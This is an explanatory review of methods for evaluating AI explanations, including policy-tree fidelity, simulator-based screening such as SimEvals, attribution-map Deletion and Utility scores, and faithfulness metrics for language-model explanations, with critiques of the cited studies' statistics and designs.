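A reader can do the task without knowing how Pac-Man works. In the paper's worked example, the reader checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,305, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,695, and arrives at action 7. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no names or known meanings. A high score would show that people trained in the subject can compare numbers and follow branches, but not that they could predict the agent's actions from the screen.

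Reading accuracy does still put a limit on how often people would match the agent. Let f be the tree's fidelity and r the share of states in which people read the tree correctly. The tree differs from the agent in 1 − f of the states, and people misread the tree in 1 − r. If these never overlap, the two kinds of error together affect (1 − f) + (1 − r) of the states. In all the others, person, tree and agent agree, so

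share of states in which people match the agent ≥ f + r − 1

If the tree's fidelity f is 0.8 and people read it with accuracy r = 0.9, they match the agent in at least 0.7 of the states. They exceed that only if some of their misreadings occur where the tree is wrong. If all of them do, and each happens to give the agent's action, people reach the maximum of 0.9. If r is 1, they match the agent in exactly 0.8 of the states. For a tree with a fidelity of 0.547 and the same reading accuracy of 0.9, the minimum is only 0.447.

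An explanation with low fidelity can make people's predictions worse. Suppose people could already predict 75% of an agent's actions by common sense. If they always follow a tree with a fidelity of 0.7, their accuracy will drop to 70%, however carefully they read it. They would do better to ignore the tree in some states, but the tree doesn't show which.

The formula holds only if both figures come from the same states. Qian and Zhao averaged fidelity over 100 games but tested how well people read the tree on four states, so their two results can't be combined in the formula. If the tree disagreed with the agent on all four, people could read it perfectly and never match the agent.

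The *ReShap* study repeated the design with 50 people and has the further problem that its questions don't match its printed Pac-Man tree. That tree starts by checking whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the feature values in its worked example are all below 13. But the four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, which matches the features and scale of the earlier tree. The questions seem to come from the first study, in which case the answers are not evidence about the new tree.

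### Fidelity against length

Making an imitator larger can usually increase its fidelity. When Terra and colleagues went from two levels per feature to six, average accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.8% and F1 from 59.1% to 75.1%, while the number of conditions rose from 14.8 to 21.3. The number of conditions listed under more than one action fell from 2.9 to 0.6, so the text was less contradictory despite being longer.

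Counting conditions measures length only roughly, because a condition with five clauses counts the same as a condition with one. When Terra and colleagues varied the share of each cluster that they kept, the count stayed at 15.9, although the conditions themselves must have changed. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposes four metrics, which cover more than one aspect of size: the difference in performance between the agent and the explanation's logic (D), the number of rules (R), the number of features (F) and the stability of the explanation (S).

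These metrics cover more than fidelity, but D compares performance rather than individual actions, so, like reward, it can't distinguish policies that perform equally well in different ways. There is also no rule for weighing one metric against another. One of Terra and colleagues' refinements raised F1 in the hill-climbing task from 87.0% to 88.9%, but added three conditions and almost doubled the number of duplicates. R and D would reflect the added complexity and perhaps the improvement, but not whether the change was worth making.

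How much fidelity is worth giving up for a shorter explanation depends on how quickly people's reading gets worse as the explanation grows. Suppose they read a short tree with a fidelity of 0.75 correctly 95% of the time, and a longer tree with a fidelity of 0.85 only 75% of the time. The guaranteed match with the agent is 0.70 for the short tree and 0.60 for the long one, so the more faithful tree may well be the worse explanation. If people read the long tree correctly 90% of the time, its guaranteed match would be 0.75, higher than the short tree's. Measuring r, the rate at which people read the explanation correctly, requires participants, while fidelity can be computed without them.

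It is also easy to measure the two on different explanations. *ReShap* prints trees cut to three levels so that people can read them, but it reports the fidelity of the full trees. The shortened trees may have much lower fidelity.

None of these studies deliberately varied fidelity and measured what people understood. Terra and colleagues had no participants, the two Pac-Man studies each used a single tree, and in *xSRL* fidelity changed along with the agent. A cleaner test would cut one agent's tree to several depths and show each depth to a different group, with a control group seeing no tree. All participants would predict the agent's own actions in the same states.

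## Trained models that screen explanations before a user study

No one can compute from an explanation alone how well people will read it, so Chen and colleagues test explanations on a trained model first. Their method, SimEvals (short for simulated evaluations), trains a neural network to answer the questions that participants in a user study would face, using the same information, and measures its accuracy on new questions. If the network does much better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains usable information and is worth showing to people. Before paying any participants, the researcher can drop explanations that add nothing.

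SimEvals deals with classifiers and similar models, which give one output per input, rather than agents. The task model is the model that the explanation describes, and the simulator is the network that takes the participant's place.

### Turning study questions into training data

Suppose the task model uses a person's age, education and occupation to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and researchers want to know which explanation best helps people predict its output. Each training example for the simulator contains one person's record and an explanation of the task model's output for that person, with that output as the correct answer. Another simulator trains on the records alone as a baseline.

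Chen and colleagues trained a new simulator for each explanation on up to 1,000 examples, tested it on 250 others, and averaged the results over three runs.

The simulated learners that Lage and colleagues used for policy summaries learned in a fixed way, by either imitation or goal inference. A SimEvals simulator learns what the explanation means entirely from training, much as a participant learns from feedback on trial questions, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how people will use the explanation. But the simulator can learn any pattern that predicts the answer, including numerical relationships that no person would notice.

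Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a weighted sum to the task model's outputs on slightly altered versions of one input, and shows the weight of each feature.
- SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features.
- Anchors gives a short list of conditions, such as a certain level of education, under which the output will almost always stay the same.
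- A GAM (generalised additive model) is a task model that scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, which then serve as the explanation.

A GAM's explanations describe only the GAM itself, so their task model always differs from the one the other three describe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of any difference in accuracy may come from the task model.

### Three tasks for simulators and people

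The first task was to predict the income model's output. The human results for it come from the earlier study by Hase and Bansal.

For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues ran their own studies online, with 20 people for each explanation and 20 for the baseline. Participants answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. In the counterfactual task, they saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and said whether a longer one would cost more. In the data-error task, they said whether an income model had learned from faulty records that listed the average age for some high earners instead of their real age. Participants couldn't detect such an error from one person's record, so each question showed scatter plots that combined the explanations for 1,000 people.

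| Task and information shown | Simulator, 16 examples | Simulator, 1,000 examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs: LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Outputs: Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Outputs: no explanation | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual: LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Counterfactual: SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Counterfactual: GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Counterfactual: no explanation | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |
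| Data errors: SHAP | – | 100% | 67.4% |
| Data errors: GAM | – | 100% | 64.4% |
| Data errors: LIME | – | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Data errors: predictions only | – | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The results support Chen and colleagues' warning not to treat the simulator's accuracy as a forecast of people's accuracy. With LIME, the simulator answered almost every counterfactual question correctly, while people got nearly a third wrong.

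In the two tasks that Chen and colleagues tested themselves, the large gaps between explanations carried over from the simulator to people. On counterfactual questions, the fully trained simulator did about 35 points better with LIME than with the next-best option, and people did 21 to 28 points better with LIME than with anything else. On data errors, the simulator did at least 24 points better with SHAP and GAM than in the other two conditions, and people did 16 to 27 points better. All of the differences for people were statistically significant.

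The small gaps were less reliable. On counterfactual questions, SHAP raised the fully trained simulator's accuracy from 60.3% to 64.9%, but people scored 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% without an explanation. GAM showed the same reversal on a smaller scale. After only 16 examples, about as much practice as participants had, the simulator ranked SHAP, GAM and the baseline in the same order as people did. This match was probably luck, because the differences were within the simulator's margin of error and the order had been different after 4 examples.

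The difference between SHAP and the baseline was not significant with human participants. The paper reports a p-value of 0.996 for it, which can't be right, because the smaller difference between GAM and the baseline has a p-value of 0.665. The two p-values may have been swapped. A simple t-test on the published averages and spreads, without correction for multiple comparisons, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for SHAP.

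Chen and colleagues write that people with SHAP did no better than random guessing. These participants seem to have done worse, since the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 35% to 48% and guessing should score 50%. In a pilot study, many participants took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. That rule should be right about half the time across all the questions the researchers could generate, but it may do worse on a particular set of 15. Feedback on 1,000 examples would train a simulator out of such a rule, while a person with 15 might keep it.

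### Why LIME answers the furniture question

An invented example shows why SHAP is so much less useful than LIME here. Suppose the height is fixed and the part of the price that depends on length is

−(length − 12)²

The price is highest at a length of 12 and falls on either side. In the data, length is spread evenly from 7 to 17, so the average of this expression is about −8.33. The table compares an item slightly shorter than 12 with one slightly longer.

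| Length | Effect of more length | Slope, as in LIME | SHAP score for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | Price rises | +1 | −0.25 + 8.33 = +8.08 |
| 12.5 | Price falls | −1 | −0.25 + 8.33 = +8.08 |

SHAP measures how much this item's length adds to its price compared with the average length, and that amount is the same in both cases. LIME measures how the price changes near this item, so the sign of its weight gives the answer. Chen and colleagues built the task from curves of this kind and used a new curve for every question so that the simulator couldn't memorise one. For theoretical reasons, they had already expected LIME to do better, so the simulation mainly confirmed a result that a short algebraic derivation could have shown.

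LIME's explanations contained the answer, but people who saw them averaged only 69.4%. Their accuracy varied far more than that of the other groups, with a standard deviation of 28 points. If each person had either learned the rule perfectly or guessed, about 39% must have learned it, and the standard deviation would have been about 26 points. Other mixtures would fit too, but Chen and colleagues also believe that many participants, though not all, had worked out how to use LIME's scores. The simulator's accuracy shows that the rule can be found, but gives little indication of how many people will find it.

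### Where the human figures for outputs came from

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One task model predicted income, and the other classified film reviews as positive or negative. They compared LIME and Anchors with three methods of their own. Prototype shows the most similar typical case and the features that make it similar. Decision Boundary changes an input step by step until the output flips. Composite combines the other four.

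In the forward test, participants predicted the outputs for the same 16 or 32 new inputs twice, first after studying 16 examples without explanations and then after studying the same examples with explanations. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. For example, the model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered review kept the funny moment but replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave most of the weight to "funny" and "moment", which correctly suggested that the output would stay positive.

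An explanation can also be accurate but give the reader no basis for predicting the model's output. For another review, Anchors gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the only condition for a positive output. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the condition no longer applied, and the explanation contained no information about what the model would do in that case.

Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the task model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by judging for themselves whether a review was positive.

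| Method | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Only two of the 20 changes were significant: LIME on the income data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so even LIME's benefit is uncertain. Nobody repeated the tests without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The practice effect was probably small, since most scores hardly changed.

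Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants would answer correctly. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, and the range for film reviews was almost the same. Composite had the second-highest average rating on the income data but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal note that they have not ruled out a link, but researchers would have little reason to expect that choosing explanations by their ratings would improve participants' predictions.

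### Two different tests of LIME

Chen and colleagues took their human figures for output prediction from the income column, which combines forward and counterfactual questions. Their simulator answered only forward questions, and it saw an explanation of the same case it had to predict. LIME's display includes its own estimate of the output, which a simulator can copy. Hase and Bansal had prevented this label leakage in the forward test by using separate test inputs.

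When Chen and colleagues removed the extra numbers and gave the simulator only LIME's weights, its accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% it reached with Anchors. Accuracy with LIME's weights was still lower than with Anchors after 100 examples (91.8% against 94.7%) and was higher only with 1,000.

The human ranking is no more certain. LIME's advantage over Anchors was about 6 points, but each method's change in accuracy had a margin of error of almost 9 points, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Chen and colleagues left out the other three methods because none had outperformed the two standard ones, although Decision Boundary had raised accuracy on the income data by 5.3 points, slightly more than Anchors did. The agreement on output prediction is therefore weak evidence for SimEvals, and most of the support comes from the other two tasks.

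### How far to trust the screening

Three tasks with two or three explanations each are a small test. A simulator that guessed at random would match people in all three about once in 18 attempts, by picking the better explanation in the first task, the best of three in the second and the best two of three in the third. The size of the differences in the human results makes a lucky match less likely, but a method meant to choose among dozens of explanations needs to be tested on more tasks.

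The human studies also had only 20 people per group. If scores vary as much as they did on the counterfactual questions, a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Some of the small differences the simulator found may therefore exist in people too.

The result of a screening can also change with the simulator. Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and repeated the counterfactual task. After 16 examples, LightGBM scored 48% with every explanation and without one. After 64, it scored 99.6% with LIME and about 48% with the others. People had 15 practice questions, and LIME was the only explanation that helped them. A researcher who trained LightGBM on about as many examples would have rejected LIME.

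Details of the task can matter just as much. SHAP and GAM were equally good at revealing the data error when it affected 30% of high earners. When it affected 5%, the simulator's accuracy was 81% with SHAP, 61% with LIME and 59% with GAM. Participants saw only one version of the error, so nobody knows whether their results would have changed in the same way.

The simulation helped Chen and colleagues design the data-error study. Even the best simulators reached only 84% to 88% when each question covered ten people, so the researchers showed participants plots of 1,000 people instead. But pilot studies with people revealed problems that the simulator could not. Participants struggled with the counterfactual task when items had three or more features, so the final version used two. A longer definition of the importance scores led many participants to use the wrong rule, so the researchers shortened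 it.

They recommend using SimEvals to choose what to test on people, and explicitly not to replace the test. They also advise checking first that an explanation is faithful, since a simulator can learn to use a misleading explanation as easily as a faithful one. If the simulator wrongly approves an explanation, the user study will probably expose the mistake after using 20 participants, but nobody will notice a wrongful rejection if rejected explanations are never tested on people. Including one or two of them in the user study would be a check that takes little extra effort.

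### Student models that see explanations only in training

Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, had already proposed a trained stand-in, but one that receives no explanations during the test. They call the task model the teacher and the simulator the student. The student learns from inputs labelled with the teacher's outputs, and its score is the share of test inputs where its output matches the teacher's.

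The baseline is a student trained without explanations. Suppose a teacher classifies film reviews, and its explanations highlight the words that mattered most. One student sees 500 reviews with the teacher's outputs and matches the teacher on 80% of new reviews. Another sees the same reviews and outputs, plus the highlights, and matches it on 84%, so the highlights improve agreement by 4 percentage points. Neither student sees highlights on the new reviews, so the second can't score well by reading the answer from them.

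Pruthi and colleagues' method tests whether explanations help a student model learn something general about the teacher, while SimEvals tests whether an explanation helps with the case it describes. An explanation could do well on one test and badly on the other. Results from the student-teacher test also depend on the choice of student and the number of training examples, so Pruthi and colleagues suggest averaging over several students and training set sizes.

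Arora and colleagues tested people in a similar arrangement. During practice, participants could edit inputs and watch how the task model's outputs and explanations changed. On new inputs, they predicted the outputs only slightly better than chance, and access to explanations made no detectable difference. This was true even for a linear model, whose explanation consists of the weights it actually uses.

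Pruthi and colleagues also ran a human study. According to Chen and colleagues, it covered two explanations and one baseline, and its results differed significantly from those of the automated students. Chen and colleagues had some reason to stress the difference because they were presenting a rival method, but they add that the student test was not meant to reproduce the conditions of a human study.

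Results from trained students can also conflict with those from other automated tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied Pruthi and colleagues' design to a question-answering model and compared the students' gains with scores from a judge-based evaluation of the same explanations. For explanations that used a template to turn feature weights into sentences, the two sets of scores correlated weakly or negatively. When two tests rank explanations in opposite orders, at most one can match the ranking people would produce.

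### A claim about people, traced to its source

Some researchers nevertheless use such scores to estimate how useful explanations are to people. Sun (2026) does so in a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The chapter, which first appeared as a conference paper in 2025, compares three ways of highlighting the input to a language model: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. The task models decided whether one sentence follows from another or whether evidence supports a claim.

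For each kind of highlight, Sun trained a simulator with the same architecture as the task model. Special symbols in the text marked the highlighted words and their rank. Every kind of highlight marked the same number of words, so that none had the advantage of showing more. Pairs of phrases gave the best results in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised F1 by up to 7.9 points over a simulator without highlights.

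The chapter extends these results to people by relying on what it calls an established positive correlation between simulator scores and human judgments of usefulness. Its limitations section goes further, calling the automated test a reliable proxy that avoids expensive human experiments. The only evidence it cites for this is the work of Pruthi and colleagues, whose automated and human results did not match, according to Chen and colleagues.

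The contradiction may arise because Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 preprint and Sun cites the version published in 2022, which may report different results. But if the human study did cover only two explanations and a baseline, it could hardly have established a strong correlation in either version.

Another difference is that Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations from the student during the test, while Sun's simulators see highlights on the test inputs. Sun argues that this is safe because highlights add no words to the input. However, which words are highlighted can itself reveal the output, for instance if a method highlights "not" mainly when the task model predicts a contradiction. Evidence that students' scores match people's when explanations are withheld would therefore not automatically apply to Sun's scores.

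The same limitations section recommends human studies to check whether the automated measures reflect how useful explanations are in practice. The thesis includes a user study, but it tests written explanations of fact-checking verdicts, so it can't show whether people would also do best with pairs of phrases.

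## Whether faithfulness scores track the truth or usefulness

Chen and colleagues advise researchers to check that an explanation is faithful before testing whether it is useful. Researchers usually check this with a computed faithfulness score, which can fail in two ways. The score may not measure faithfulness at all, or it may measure it well but more faithful explanations may not help people more. One study tested whether more faithful explanations help people more, using maps that explain image classifiers. Another tested whether the scores measure faithfulness, using texts that explain language models' answers.

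### The Deletion score

An attribution map marks the parts of a picture that mattered most for a classifier's output. To calculate the Deletion score, a program removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's confidence in its original answer after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop early and the area should be small.

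Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a picture shows a wolf, and two maps rank the pixels differently.

| Share of the picture removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Confidence, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Map A has the smaller area, so it counts as more faithful. The program has to replace the removed pixels with something, and this favours methods that use the same replacement internally, as Occlusion Sensitivity did in the tests on Atari agents. A picture with a quarter of its pixels blacked out is also unlike the classifier's training images, so the classifier's confidence may fall for that reason alone. One variant, ROAR, retrains the classifier after each removal to avoid this, but it then tests a different classifier from the one the map explains.

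The areas also mean little without a comparison. If a random ranking of the pixels gave 0.25, map A would be barely better than chance. *ICE* (2026) criticises earlier work on language models for relying on raw faithfulness scores with no random baseline, and finds that conclusions about faithfulness can reverse when the test settings change.

### Three tasks with attribution maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared Deletion with the benefit that people got from six kinds of attribution map. They used three tasks:

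- Husky or wolf: the classifier had learned from biased pictures and decided by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than by the animal.
- Leaves: the classifier told apart two plant families that lay people cannot distinguish by shape, apparently by the veins or edges of the leaves.
- Foxes: a standard classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when.

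In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Some groups saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so the maps could not reveal the answers. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the pictures, so naming the right animal every time would have scored 50%.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed 723, after dropping those who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check. Each task had eight groups of about 30: one for each kind of map, one without maps, and one with a map that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier. The measure of benefit, Utility, divides where the general score subtracts:

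Utility = accuracy of people who studied with maps / accuracy of people who studied without maps

The published figures combine the three rounds and are close to a simple average. In the husky task, for example, people who studied with Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% and people without maps averaged 61.6%, a ratio of 1.34.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
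| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly in the husky task, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did in the leaf task. No method helped in the fox task. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, evidently because only it helped significantly in two tasks, although Grad-CAM has a higher average across those two tasks.

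Utility is a ratio, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. People without maps already predicted 75.2% of the outputs for leaves, so even perfect predictions would give a Utility of only 1.33, which is lower than Grad-CAM's in the husky task.

The study also cost less than most. Participants needed only five to eight minutes, so testing one method on one task cost about $50, according to Colin and colleagues. Researchers have much less reason to use a proxy when lay people can do a task that quickly.

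### Utility and Deletion

Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relation between Utility and Deletion. In the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful maps had some of the best Deletion scores. Colin and colleagues call this alarming and suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may come at the expense of usefulness.

The data can't support that suggestion. Each task provides six points, one for each method, so an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. Pooling the husky and leaf tasks gives 12 points but mixes two scales with different upper limits. Five of the six methods use gradients, so they are not independent examples. Even a reliable negative correlation among existing methods would not show that making any one of them more faithful would make it less useful.

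The human scores are noisy too. Each group in the leaf task gave about 630 answers. Even if these were all independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups' scores by about 0.03, which is the spread among the best five maps. A second user study might therefore rank these maps differently, so no proxy could reliably reproduce their ranking.

The study makes it unlikely that Deletion tracks usefulness closely enough to replace the user study. The fox task adds a practical warning that doesn't depend on ranking the methods, because the Deletion scores for the fox maps had no distinctive pattern from which a researcher could have expected that none of the maps would help.

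People's results on one task were also a poor predictor of results on another. Across the six methods, the published Utility figures for huskies and leaves correlate at only about 0.2. Saliency tied for last on the husky task and for first on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps obscure a large cue such as snow but suit fine details such as veins. If so, a proxy would have to account for the kind of cue the classifier uses, which is often what researchers want to learn from the explanation.

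### Simpler maps and similar features

Colin and colleagues also tried two other computed measures. One was the complexity of each map, which they estimated from how far JPEG compression could shrink it, since a smooth patch takes up less space than thousands of scattered dots. In the husky task, simpler maps were more useful, and the correlation appeared strong. The leaf task gave no clear result, and in the fox task the maps didn't help. The evidence for a link therefore comes from six methods in one task, where the cue was the background. Coarse maps may have helped there because they matched a coarse cue, rather than because people generally learn more from simple maps.

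Colin and colleagues' second measure uses a program that approximates human judgments of visual similarity to compare the areas that a map highlights in the two classes. If a map marks the ears of both kit foxes and red foxes, a viewer learns that the classifier uses the ears but not whether it responds to their shape, size or colour. The study found that maps were less useful when these areas looked more alike. All the fox maps scored high on similarity.

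The correlation was strong across all methods and tasks, but there were only three tasks. Much of it could come from the contrast between the fox task and the other two, and the fox task differs from the husky and leaf tasks in many other ways. The idea is still promising, because a researcher could use it to find out, before any user study, that no attribution map is likely to help.

### Other scores, and the decision itself

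A common alternative to Deletion scores a map by how well it matches the areas people have marked as important. This method fails badly when the classifier has learned to rely on the wrong features. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, but the annotators will have outlined the wolf. The faithful map therefore scores close to zero, while an unfaithful map that highlights the wolf scores well.

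*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared automatic scores with people's performance. According to Colin and colleagues, the study's results show that an attribution map's agreement with human annotations does not correlate with how much the map helps people make decisions.

Later results for other kinds of explanation are consistent with the findings of Colin and colleagues. These include the 2026 comparison of counterfactual metrics with people's ratings and the user studies in *xSRL*, but neither repeats the test by Colin and colleagues.

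Colin and colleagues' measure is also a stand-in, because people rarely need to predict a classifier for its own sake and more often have to decide whether to accept its answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that how well people predict an AI system can be a misleading guide to how well they make decisions with it.

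A faithfulness score that agreed perfectly with the results of prediction tests could still lead a researcher to the explanation that is worse for decisions. In a hypothetical example, a system is right in 80% of cases. With explanation A, people predict its answer 95% of the time but always accept it, so their decisions are right in 80% of cases. With explanation B, they predict its answer only 80% of the time but notice and correct half of its mistakes, so their decisions are right in 90%. Explanation A would score higher on a prediction test, although B leads to better decisions.

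### Explanations whose truth is known

To check whether a score measures faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. These are hard to find because, as Anthropic pointed out in 2026, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown.

One solution is to build a known cause of the model's predictions into its training data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers labelled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews was right more than 97% of the time, which it could achieve only by using those words. They made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the model's attention, the internal weights that researchers often read as an explanation.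 Attention was therefore hardly better as an explanation than a random choice of words.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extended the idea to explanations written in sentences. Suppose the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. They give one copy of a language model the false fact that she is a researcher, and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

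A good metric applied to the first copy should score the researcher explanation above the lawyer explanation. Zaman and Srivastava call the rate at which this happens diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A metric that scored explanations at random would get 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava built such pairs for four tasks: checking facts, counting objects of a given type, completing analogies about cities and countries, and answering 200 questions that required several facts. In the counting task, one model might treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, which leaves the number of fruits unchanged. They wrote the explanations themselves, because a model's own explanation may not mention the planted fact.

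Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether the models had learned the planted facts, by comparing how likely the two explanations were under each model. The check worked almost perfectly for fact-checking but failed for the analogies, probably because false claims about famous capitals were hard to plant. They regard the analogy results as unreliable.

### Seven ways to score an explanation

Some of the metrics apply to an explanation written after the answer. Others apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The first version of the paper tested seven:

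- Simulatability measures how much the explanation improves another model's prediction of the answer. The simulator here was a small language model.
- Counterfactual Edits inserts a random word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.
- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. A larger fall counts as more faithful.
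- Adding Mistakes swaps a word in the reasoning for its opposite and scores the result in the same way.
- Filler Tokens replaces the whole reasoning with dots, again scoring the fall in confidence.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning. Here a fall in confidence counts against the explanation, since the meaning should not have changed.
- CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to find which words in the question influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation. The closer the match, the higher the score.

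The Counterfactual Edits metric is especially easy to game, because an explanation that repeated every word of the question would always pass. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a comparison of 75 models, examines how far developers could game such metrics.

The published version dropped Counterfactual Edits, which requires the model to write a new explanation after each change and so cannot score the ready-made pairs. It applied CC-SHAP both to reasoning before the answer and to explanations after it. The table gives the published diagnosticity for two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. It leaves out the analogy task.

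| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen / Gemma | Counting, Qwen / Gemma | Several facts, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
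| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler Tokens was the best metric in five of the six columns. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.14 on questions that required several facts to less than 0.02 on counting, both with Qwen. Even in fact-checking, where it did best, it scored the wrong explanation higher in roughly one pair in six with Qwen and one in nine with Gemma.

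The paper states that no other metric significantly beat chance on questions requiring several facts. That seems to be a mistake, because CC-SHAP scored 0.658 with Gemma, which is more than four standard errors above chance (0.5) if the score comes from all 200 questions.

### Why simulatability scored at chance

Simulatability could hardly have done better on this test, because it measures only whether an explanation leads to the answer, and both explanations in each pair lead to the same one. A simulator given "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" will predict the answer "no" just as easily as one given "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer".

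The first version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper counted a tie as a failure, and simulatability scored only 0.013 on fact-checking with Qwen. The second version gave half a point for a tie, and the score rose to 0.501. If nothing else changed, about 98% of the pairs were ties, and simulatability was right about as often as it was wrong on the rest.

The same problem arose with the robot that supposedly slows down for yellow paint, where a false explanation predicted every slowdown. The result is good evidence that success at predicting one answer does not establish faithfulness, but because no people took part, it is not evidence that simulatability fails to predict usefulness. A simulator could tell the two explanations apart if it had to predict the model's answer to another question, such as whether Rihanna has passed a bar exam. Counterfactual simulatability is based on this idea.

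### What Filler Tokens responds to

How well Filler Tokens works depends heavily on how researchers calculate the score. In an invented example, the model that treats Rihanna as a researcher answers "no" with 90% confidence when given only dots. The table shows three ways of scoring the two explanations.

| | Researcher (faithful) | Lawyer (unfaithful) | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the explanation | 0.95 | 0.70 | |
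| Fall in confidence when dots replace it | 0.05 | −0.20 | Faithful |
| Size of the change in either direction | 0.05 | 0.20 | Unfaithful |
| Does the answer change? | No | No | Tie |

The first version of the paper used the size of the change, and the published version uses the fall. With Gemma, diagnosticity rose between the versions from 0.280 to 0.893 on fact-checking and from 0.266 to 0.843 on counting. The paper's conclusion changed accordingly. The first version reported that the metrics often failed to beat chance and that Paraphrasing was the most reliable, while the published version recommends Filler Tokens.

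Zaman and Srivastava changed the formula because an explanation shouldn't get credit for making the model less confident in its answer. That reason is sensible, but they made the change after posting the first results, so the new winner needs to be tested on fresh tasks.

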